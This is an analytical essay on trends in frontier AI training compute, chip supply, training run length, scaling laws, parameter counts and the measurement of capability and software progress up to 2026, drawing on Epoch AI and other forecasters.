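You's reasoning was mainly about chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of that size would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. Using about half of the company's chips for three months would have left too few for research and serving customers. Continuing to release a model with a hundred times the training compute every two years would have required capacity to grow tenfold each year. A three-year gap between such models would still have required nearly fivefold growth each year.

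Developers could also get large gains from reinforcement learning on an existing model, which took much less compute than a bigger pretraining run. A developer under pressure to release something better therefore had little reason to wait for the bigger run. But the compute used for reinforcement learning was rising fast, and Epoch AI's researchers thought its growth could not last much more than a year. They expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

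The shortage of chips has since eased. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That site alone could perform 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit throughput, about nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Developers now have the hardware for a record training run, but this does not show that any of them has completed one.

### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

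Several estimates from 2026 suggested that the record had already been broken. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos preview, quotes speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. Another outside estimate was 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5, which matches the 8-bit calculation for a 300-megawatt run.

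Greenblatt based the figure on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, which is better evidence of how much the company could have used than of how much it did use. Greenblatt also notes that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's trend would predict anyway. The line fitted to the 42 models puts a typical top-five model released in April 2026 at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches 10²⁷ that August.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes such high figures harder to believe. Many "used considerably less", according to the passage backslashN quotes, and even 10²⁶ is less than a third of the estimate for Grok 3, released in early 2025. Mythos may be an exception, but in the same thread Nesov considers a figure of only 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5, which he groups with Mythos.

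The recent trend depends heavily on the choice between these figures. The table adds hypothetical models with April 2026 release dates to the original 42.

| Models added for 2026 | Growth per year since 2020 | Growth per year since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Mythos and GPT-5.5 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 times | 6.2 times |
| Mythos at 3 × 10²⁶ and two other Claude models at 10²⁶ | 4.3 times | 3.4 times |

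The lower estimate seems more likely for Anthropic because it follows from a statement the company has made about its own models, whereas the higher figures assume that it used a large share of its chips for one run. OpenAI has made no comparable statement about GPT-5.5, and 10²⁷ remains possible.

You's forecast may therefore turn out to be right. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next larger model to January 2027. Nesov expects that model to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from his earlier estimate of 6 × 10²⁷.

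The disclosure also casts doubt on Epoch AI's projection that there would be around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Epoch identified Grok 3 as the first such model, and its table had three by September 2025. If most of a leading developer's models in 2026 were below that threshold, 30 looks too high, although outsiders cannot reliably count the models above it.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

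A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, has faster chips or lasts longer. Epoch AI measured all three for the ten largest models at each point since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

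The shares use logarithms because the three factors multiply. Together, the factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, slightly less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. The two figures differ because different models lack data for different factors. Utilization may also have contributed, growing about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for closer to half of the growth.

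A single pair of models can differ considerably from the average. The same breakdown is possible for GPT-4, using leaked figures, and GPT-4.5, using middle estimates.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | 63,000 H100s | 2.5 times |
| Days | 95 | 122 | 1.3 times |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.2 times |
| Utilization | 33% | 39% | 1.2 times |

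The total increase is about twelvefold in just under two years, or 3.6 times a year. Nearly half of it came from the change of chip, and only about a tenth from the longer run. Chip performance jumps with each new generation, so a developer that trains one model just before a new generation arrives and the next just after will appear to scale unusually fast.

### The limit on run length

Longer training runs cannot keep contributing a third of the growth in compute. To finish by a given date, a longer run must start earlier, which commits the developer to older chips and training methods. Past a certain length, the developer would do better to wait and start with improved ones.

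Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, and that the developer fixes both when the run starts. For a given finishing date and budget, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to

T × g⁻ᵀ

This is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own estimate has the same median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

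The length of training runs for the top five models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms would bring that date forward. If algorithms improved sixfold each year instead of threefold, the best run would last less than six months.

The limit is less strict in practice than in the formula. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort. They can also keep training a finished model, which spreads the compute over several releases.

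If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, compute growth falls from five times a year to about 3.6. With the older figures for all top-ten models, it falls to 2.4 times a year, all of it from more and faster chips. Developers could keep the previous pace by adding chips more quickly, either at one site or across several connected sites, which makes chip supply the next constraint.

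### Chip supply and spending

Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in its sales for the quarter ending in July.

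Quarterly chip sales add to the total capacity available to train models, which also includes chips from earlier years. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that this total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A more recent figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is 2.6-fold in a year. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the growth rate of total capacity should move toward that of sales, and it appears to be doing so.

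The leading developers have been expanding faster than the market. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. Each dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If both companies benefited fully from that, Anthropic's compute would have grown about 6 times a year and OpenAI's about 4.5 times. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, because the company recently paid extra for short-term capacity.

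Spending on this scale can support fivefold annual growth in training compute for a while, but only if the largest run uses a growing share of the world's chips. Runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year, so the computing power behind the largest run has to grow 3.6 times a year to sustain fivefold growth. If world capacity grows 2.6 times a year, the largest run's share of it has to rise by nearly 40% each year.

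Training compute still has room to grow faster than world AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to the leading developers, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A run on 200,000 H100s would have used 12% of that fleet. If the fleet grew only as fast as world capacity, a run that kept up with the training compute trend would need half of it after about four and a half years. If runs also stopped getting longer at the start of that period, this would happen after a little over two years.

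A lack of money seems unlikely to stop the growth before then. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing will probably not be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. The industry as a whole has less room to grow faster, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and, in Epoch AI's view, much faster chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

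Data centre construction also points to slower growth. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 today. Unless another company builds a larger site first, the largest data centre's capacity would grow only a little over twofold a year.

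Fivefold annual growth could therefore continue into 2027, especially if the leading developers use hardware they already have for larger runs. After that, a slowdown seems more likely than not. Once runs stop getting longer and developers stop gaining a larger share of the world's chips, training compute can grow only as fast as total capacity. At 2.6 times a year, a tenfold increase would take about 29 months, compared with 17 on the current trend.

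## How compute can grow without larger models, and for how long

Pretraining compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If N stays fixed, D must grow in proportion to compute, so a fivefold annual increase in compute requires five times as many tokens each year. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can also raise total compute without a larger model or more human text.

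### Two rules for dividing compute

Developers use scaling laws to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and the two best-known laws give very different answers.

| Scaling law | Size grows as | Tokens grow as | Growth in size when compute grows 5 times | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Chinchilla (2022) | C^0.5 | C^0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

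Under the Chinchilla rule, if compute grows fivefold each year, models should become about 2.2 times larger each year, or 11 times larger in three years. The rule therefore does not explain a long plateau in model size, even though it favours smaller models than Kaplan's rule does.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read some of their results from the middle of runs, before the learning rate had come down. This made training on less data look less effective than it was and distorted the fitted trend. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

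The Chinchilla paper had a problem of its own. One of its three methods implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the other two supported the ratio of 20 that Chinchilla itself used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20:

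loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The second is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little data.

As Erdil points out, the switch from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling laws could shrink models only once. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have had about 51 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A developer that adopted the new rule could use about 12 times GPT-3's compute before it needed a larger model than GPT-3. If compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level in a year and a half.

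### Overtraining to save on inference

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute and ignores the cost of serving users. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add that cost. For a chosen level of loss, they minimise

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens served)

where "tokens served" covers everything the model reads and writes for users over its lifetime. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss, but each token it serves takes less compute.

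The table applies the corrected formula to a model with Chinchilla's loss that will serve 10 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Serving compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
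| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

The model that uses the least total compute is about half of Chinchilla's size. It takes 30% more compute to train but 26% less overall. If the model will serve 100 trillion tokens, the best size falls to about 21 billion parameters, and training takes 2.7 times as much compute as Chinchilla did. Sardana and colleagues get similar results with the original coefficients. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which reduces total compute by 28%.

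They also trained 47 models to test whether such long runs work. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for some larger ones. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts, so the last row of the table probably understates the data a 20-billion-parameter model would need.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, so pretraining compute rose 7.5-fold with no change in model size. Erdil names the surge in demand after ChatGPT as a major reason for adding training data instead of parameters. Reasoning models add to the pressure to keep models small, because they may write many tokens for each one the user sees.

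Overtraining can keep raising training compute at a fixed model size only while the number of tokens served grows faster than the number of training tokens. If the two grow in proportion, the formula gives a nearly constant ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the best model size again grows at close to the Chinchilla rate.

### Sparser models and distillation

Mixture-of-experts models can make good use of more data per active parameter than dense models. Citing *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Nesov puts the best ratio of tokens to active parameters at about three times the dense ratio when one in eight parameters is active, and about six times when one in thirty is. A developer who switched from a dense model to the sparser of these could therefore use about six times the compute effectively without adding active parameters. But total parameters would rise thirtyfold, so greater sparsity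 can explain a plateau in active parameters, not in total parameters.

Hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fits a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, the predicted loss keeps falling until 98.5% of the parameters are inactive, the highest share considered. But very sparse models use chips less efficiently, partly because the chips have to exchange more data. In an example with four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could not complete the planned number of operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 already have 96–97% of their parameters inactive, although the limit will differ on a larger cluster.

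Distillation lets developers release smaller models. The simplest method is to have a large model write training data for a small one, while other methods also use the large model's internal probabilities. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. A developer still has to train the large model first, and compute estimates for the small one usually leave that training out. Distillation can therefore hide growth in model size for a while, but further gains eventually require a better large model to distill from.

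### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning can raise training compute with no change to the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* combines a scaling law for reinforcement learning with the Chinchilla law for pretraining, and compares 400 ways of dividing each compute budget between the two stages. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, while the best number of pretraining tokens stays close to the Chinchilla figure. The paper concludes that, at large budgets, reinforcement learning compute should grow in proportion to pretraining compute.

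Reinforcement learning compute will therefore probably grow much faster than pretraining compute only temporarily. Raising it from 5% of pretraining compute to 100% increases total training compute 1.9-fold, which is only about five months of growth at the current trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used about two-thirds as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If OpenAI kept that model's pretraining fixed and raised total compute fivefold a year, reinforcement learning would use 7 times as much compute as pretraining after one year and 41 times as much after two. Neglecting pretraining could also slow the gains from reinforcement learning, since in the experiments the rate at which it improved a model depended largely on how much pretraining data the model had seen.

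Synthetic data increases the compute used per training token. If the model that writes the data has ten times as many active parameters as the model being trained, the developer uses more than four times the usual compute per token. Developers can generate synthetic text with no obvious limit, but more of it does not necessarily make a better model. In 2024, Epoch AI considered the benefits reliable only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding.

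### How much growth these changes can cover

The table estimates how long each of the one-time changes could sustain fivefold annual growth with no increase in active parameters.

| Change | Possible increase in compute | Growth covered |
|---|---|---|
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, starting at GPT-3 | 12 times | 18 months |
| Tenfold overtraining, as Epoch AI estimates for Llama 3 70B | 10 times | 17 months |
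| From a dense model to one with 30 times as many total as active parameters | 6 times | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning from 5% to 100% of pretraining | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Together, these changes would cover about four and a half years of growth in training compute. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion active parameters could use some 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. That would account for most of the growth since 2020 without any increase in active parameters. Developers may not be able to combine the changes in full, because overtraining and sparsity both require more data. This hypothetical model would need 210 trillion pretraining tokens.

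### Testing a 10²⁷ FLOP run at GPT-4's size

According to leaked reports, GPT-4 has about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches the hardware estimate, but the inputs to both came from the same leaks.

Some outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are around 10²⁷ FLOP. If such a model had GPT-4's active size and all of its compute went into pretraining, it would need

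10²⁷ ÷ (6 × 280 × 10⁹) ≈ 600 trillion tokens

or 46 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the usable stock of public human text is worth about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The run would need twice the central estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repeated data, so multiplying it by the number of times a developer can repeat the data would count repetition twice. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens and that developers can use 10–40% of it, or 51 trillion to 204 trillion different tokens, without much loss of quality. Epoch AI then multiplies this by two to five to account for repetition. To reach 600 trillion tokens, a developer would have to go through the usable text between 3 and 12 times.

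How much harm this would do is uncertain. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports training hundreds of small models on repeated data and finding that each extra pass did more damage than the last, especially to larger models. One test used 500 million tokens of text and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For that budget, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The paper's own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and that model predicted text much better.

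But the damage depends on how large the model is relative to its data. The smaller model in that test had 1.4 parameters per unique token, whereas a 280-billion-parameter model with 150 trillion unique tokens would have about 0.002, so four passes might do little harm. Lovelace and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters from growing too large, cut the damage by about 70%. Cost may also encourage repetition, since *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) finds that the best plan shifts toward less data and more passes as data becomes more expensive.

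Even with enough text, the run would be an inefficient way to reach a given loss. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model with 1.2 trillion parameters could match it with 20 trillion tokens and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh of the compute. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the models behind the formula and GPT-4 is not dense. The run's smaller model would need less compute to serve each token, and after about 450 trillion tokens the savings would offset its extra training compute. At Claude Opus's input price of $5 per million tokens, serving that many would bring in about $2.2 billion, so a popular model could plausibly do it. Overtraining on this scale could make commercial sense, but not for a developer that wanted the most capable model 10²⁷ FLOP could produce.

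At least one of the assumptions probably has to give.

| What changes | What the run would look like |
|---|---|
| Larger active size | 560 billion active parameters and 300 trillion tokens, or 1.2 trillion active parameters and 140 trillion tokens |
| More reinforcement learning | Half of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, and pretraining needs 300 trillion tokens |
| Synthetic data | 300 trillion generated tokens supplement the public text |
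| Lower compute | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 60 trillion tokens |

Images and video could also provide training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, though a language model may learn much less from a token of video than from a token of text.

For most models, the compute figure is probably the one to revise, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer did use 10²⁷ FLOP, the most likely explanation seems to be more active parameters combined with substantial reinforcement learning.

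The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on growth at a constant model size. Training a model with 280 billion active parameters on 300 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025. With 100 billion active parameters, the figure assumed for GPT-5, it takes only 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer at this limit doubled its tokens with synthetic data and used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, its total compute would increase fourfold. That would cover about 10 months of growth at the long-run rate.

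Larger models would postpone the data problem considerably. Epoch AI calculates that the stock of public data is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if developers follow the Chinchilla ratio. After that, they could keep the data fixed and enlarge only the model, which might allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### Memory in serving hardware

Nesov instead attributes the plateau in total parameters to the servers available before 2025, which could not run much larger models at an acceptable speed. If a model does not fit in one tightly connected group of chips, each token must pass through several groups in sequence, which adds to the time spent reading parameters from memory.

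Nesov allows 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model, which gives 80 tokens a second if speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass. In this calculation, half of the memory holds parameters in a 4-bit format and the other half holds data about users' conversations. If a group of chips takes t milliseconds to read all its memory, a pass through n groups takes about t × (n + 1) ÷ 2. An H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read its memory, so a pass takes about 30 milliseconds on two servers, which is within the limit, and 40 on three, which exceeds it.

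| Hardware | Year in wide use | Memory per group | Groups in sequence | Largest practical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 2 | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra "Kyber" rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 4 | 442 trillion |

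On these assumptions, the limit rose more than twentyfold in 2025. Nesov argues that a model trained with the compute available in 2024 should have had about 4.2 trillion total parameters, over three times what the hardware could serve well. For 2026, Nesov assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 120 tokens per active parameter and eight times as many total as active parameters, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total. A model of that size fits on the new racks.

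The forecast for 2028 is 240 trillion total parameters. It assumes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a much sparser model, with 30 times as many total parameters as active ones. Such a model would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, including images and video. To make up for this 4.5-fold shortfall, Nesov uses 2.1 times as many active parameters and 2.1 passes over the data. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters, and so about 240 trillion in total.

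The argument fits the largest open models fairly well, since they stayed near 1 trillion parameters until 2026 and then grew quickly. In a related 2023 analysis, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that eight H100s could not serve a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second, and put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters.

Memory cannot explain why some leading models shrank so far below the limit. GPT-4o probably had about 200 billion parameters, far fewer than an H200 server could hold, so demand for cheap and fast output must have mattered too. Models larger than the limit can also be served. GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters exceed it, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes OpenAI serving the model on clusters of 128 GPUs at three times the cost of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Erdil thought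 in 2024 that existing hardware could serve even a 100-trillion-parameter model, at about $3,000 per million output tokens. Few customers would pay that. Nesov expects the 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 to cost about $70 per million, because it would run on much better hardware and use only a thirtieth of its parameters for each token.

Readers of the forecast raised several objections:

- **Serving across groups.** Developers can spread experts over many groups of chips, as DeepSeek did with V3, and so serve larger models on older hardware. Nesov replies that the repeated exchanges between groups would make the largest models too slow or expensive.
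- **The ratio of data to parameters.** Some newer experiments suggest that the best ratio rises with compute. If so, the best models would be smaller than Nesov predicts. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, but mainly as a starting assumption.
- **Sparsity.** Sparse models need more data per active parameter, so they lose some of their advantage when data is scarce. Nesov agrees, and this weakens the case for such a sparse model in 2028.

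Nvidia may also deliver the Kyber racks late, although Nesov expects other systems to fill most of the gap.

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is a larger problem for the forecast, which depends on how much compute developers put into pretraining. The same assumptions give about 5 trillion total parameters in 2026, instead of 10 trillion, with the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Nesov has since considered for Claude Fable 5. Nesov has also cut the compute figure for Anthropic's next large model fourfold. The same cut to the 2028 figure would reduce the forecast from 240 trillion parameters to about 84 trillion, or to 27 trillion if developers kept the sparsity that Nesov assumes for 2026. Models with tens of trillions of parameters by 2028 therefore look plausible, but 240 trillion would require both a much larger training run and a much sparser design than current evidence supports.

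## Tracking capability growth when neither number is published

Forecasters use parameter counts and training compute mainly to predict other things. Total parameters still give a fair idea of how much server memory a model needs and how many obscure facts it can recall. Training compute indicates roughly what a run cost and which companies could afford it. Since late 2024, neither has been a good guide to how fast the best models are improving.

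### Progress at a constant size

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, so it can compare models over periods in which any single benchmark would become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

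Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, so the two rates mostly describe successive periods and don't show how fast non-reasoning models would have improved if developers had kept concentrating on them. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI earlier dated a 90% acceleration in ECI scores to April 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

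Anyone who tracked only parameter counts would have missed this progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 the following January, although both have about 1 trillion parameters. That is 14 points a year, the same rate as the frontier's. Most of the gain came with K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that had already reached 146.1 in November. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7 in less than a month with no change in size.

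Training compute would also have been misleading. GPT-5 scores 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, which is about two years of progress at the non-reasoning pace. It came out only five months later, and its estimated training compute was roughly a fifth of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which training compute figures don't include, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting used.

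### Effective compute

Researchers try to account for better training methods by adjusting the compute figure. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

If a developer can now reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute it took on a reference date, 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. This efficiency gain is usually called algorithmic progress, but Ho prefers "software progress" because part of the gain comes from better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes two ways to observe it, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in capability at fixed compute.

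Ho collected the published estimates, including those from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, a 2025 study by Scher, a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

| Estimate | Training covered | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
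| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Scher, overall judgement | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year at the lowest of these central estimates and 50-fold at Ho's best guess. Ho's range alone gives growth of 10-fold to 250-fold a year.

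The ECI data offer a rough check. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models at about the same time and with similar methods, so the differences between them mostly reflect scale. Compute rises about 53-fold from the smallest to the largest, and the score rises from 115.4 to 129.0, or 7.9 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a frontier gain of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow about 59-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, software must account for the remaining factor of nearly 12, which is close to Ho's guess. But the estimate is very sensitive to which models are compared. The implied software gain is only 4-fold a year using the slope between the two smaller models, and 270-fold using the slope between the two larger ones.

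### What the software estimates mix together

A common method is to find models with about the same capability and measure how quickly training compute falls from older to newer ones. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by Ho's figures, used a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Statistical models avoid such results by assuming that every developer has equally good software at any given time. That assumption is clearly false, and Ho reports an argument by Whitfill that it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

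Even a perfect estimate would combine several factors. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a third term, separate from compute and algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports this at small scale. It paired training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

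Those two figures multiply to 44, but the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap. Together, the changes it tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains from individual innovations will therefore tend to overstate progress. The data experiment probably understates it, because it left out synthetic data and post-training, and because many changes to model design help only in much larger runs.

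Distillation makes software look more efficient than it is, because the usual compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger teacher model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Post-training is even harder to measure because developers publish little about the compute it uses. A 2023 study that Ho cites found that individual techniques have produced gains equivalent to those from 5 to 30 times more training compute. Nobody has enough data to turn such figures into a reliable annual rate.

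Some software gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in compute efficiency over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the move from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these make up 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

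The measured rate of efficiency gains depends on the starting point. If a developer trains larger and larger Transformers without improving the design, they appear increasingly efficient compared with an LSTM but show no progress compared with an earlier Transformer. Some of what the formula for effective compute counts as software progress may therefore result from growing compute, and would slow if compute stopped growing. The evidence is still thin, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude.

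Close agreement between published figures is therefore less reassuring when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar rates of progress: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a fourfold gain each year, and an estimate of a threefold gain each year. The third is based on the falling price of running models, not on the compute used to train them.

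### The August 2026 audit

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast capability milestones from public data and found that the data could not support the analysis. Costa's record covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. Training compute figures exist for 43 systems. The other 19 are all closed and include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR time horizons exist for 26 systems, all closed.

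| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute figure | 7 | 36 |
| No training compute figure | 19 | 0 |

Only the seven systems in the first cell can show how time horizons change with training compute. Compute and release date tend to rise together, and a regression that tries to separate them has to estimate an intercept and two slopes from those seven points. That leaves four degrees of freedom, too few to also control for differences between developers or the amount of post-training. Even a smooth trend through the points cannot show which of these factors lengthened the time horizons.

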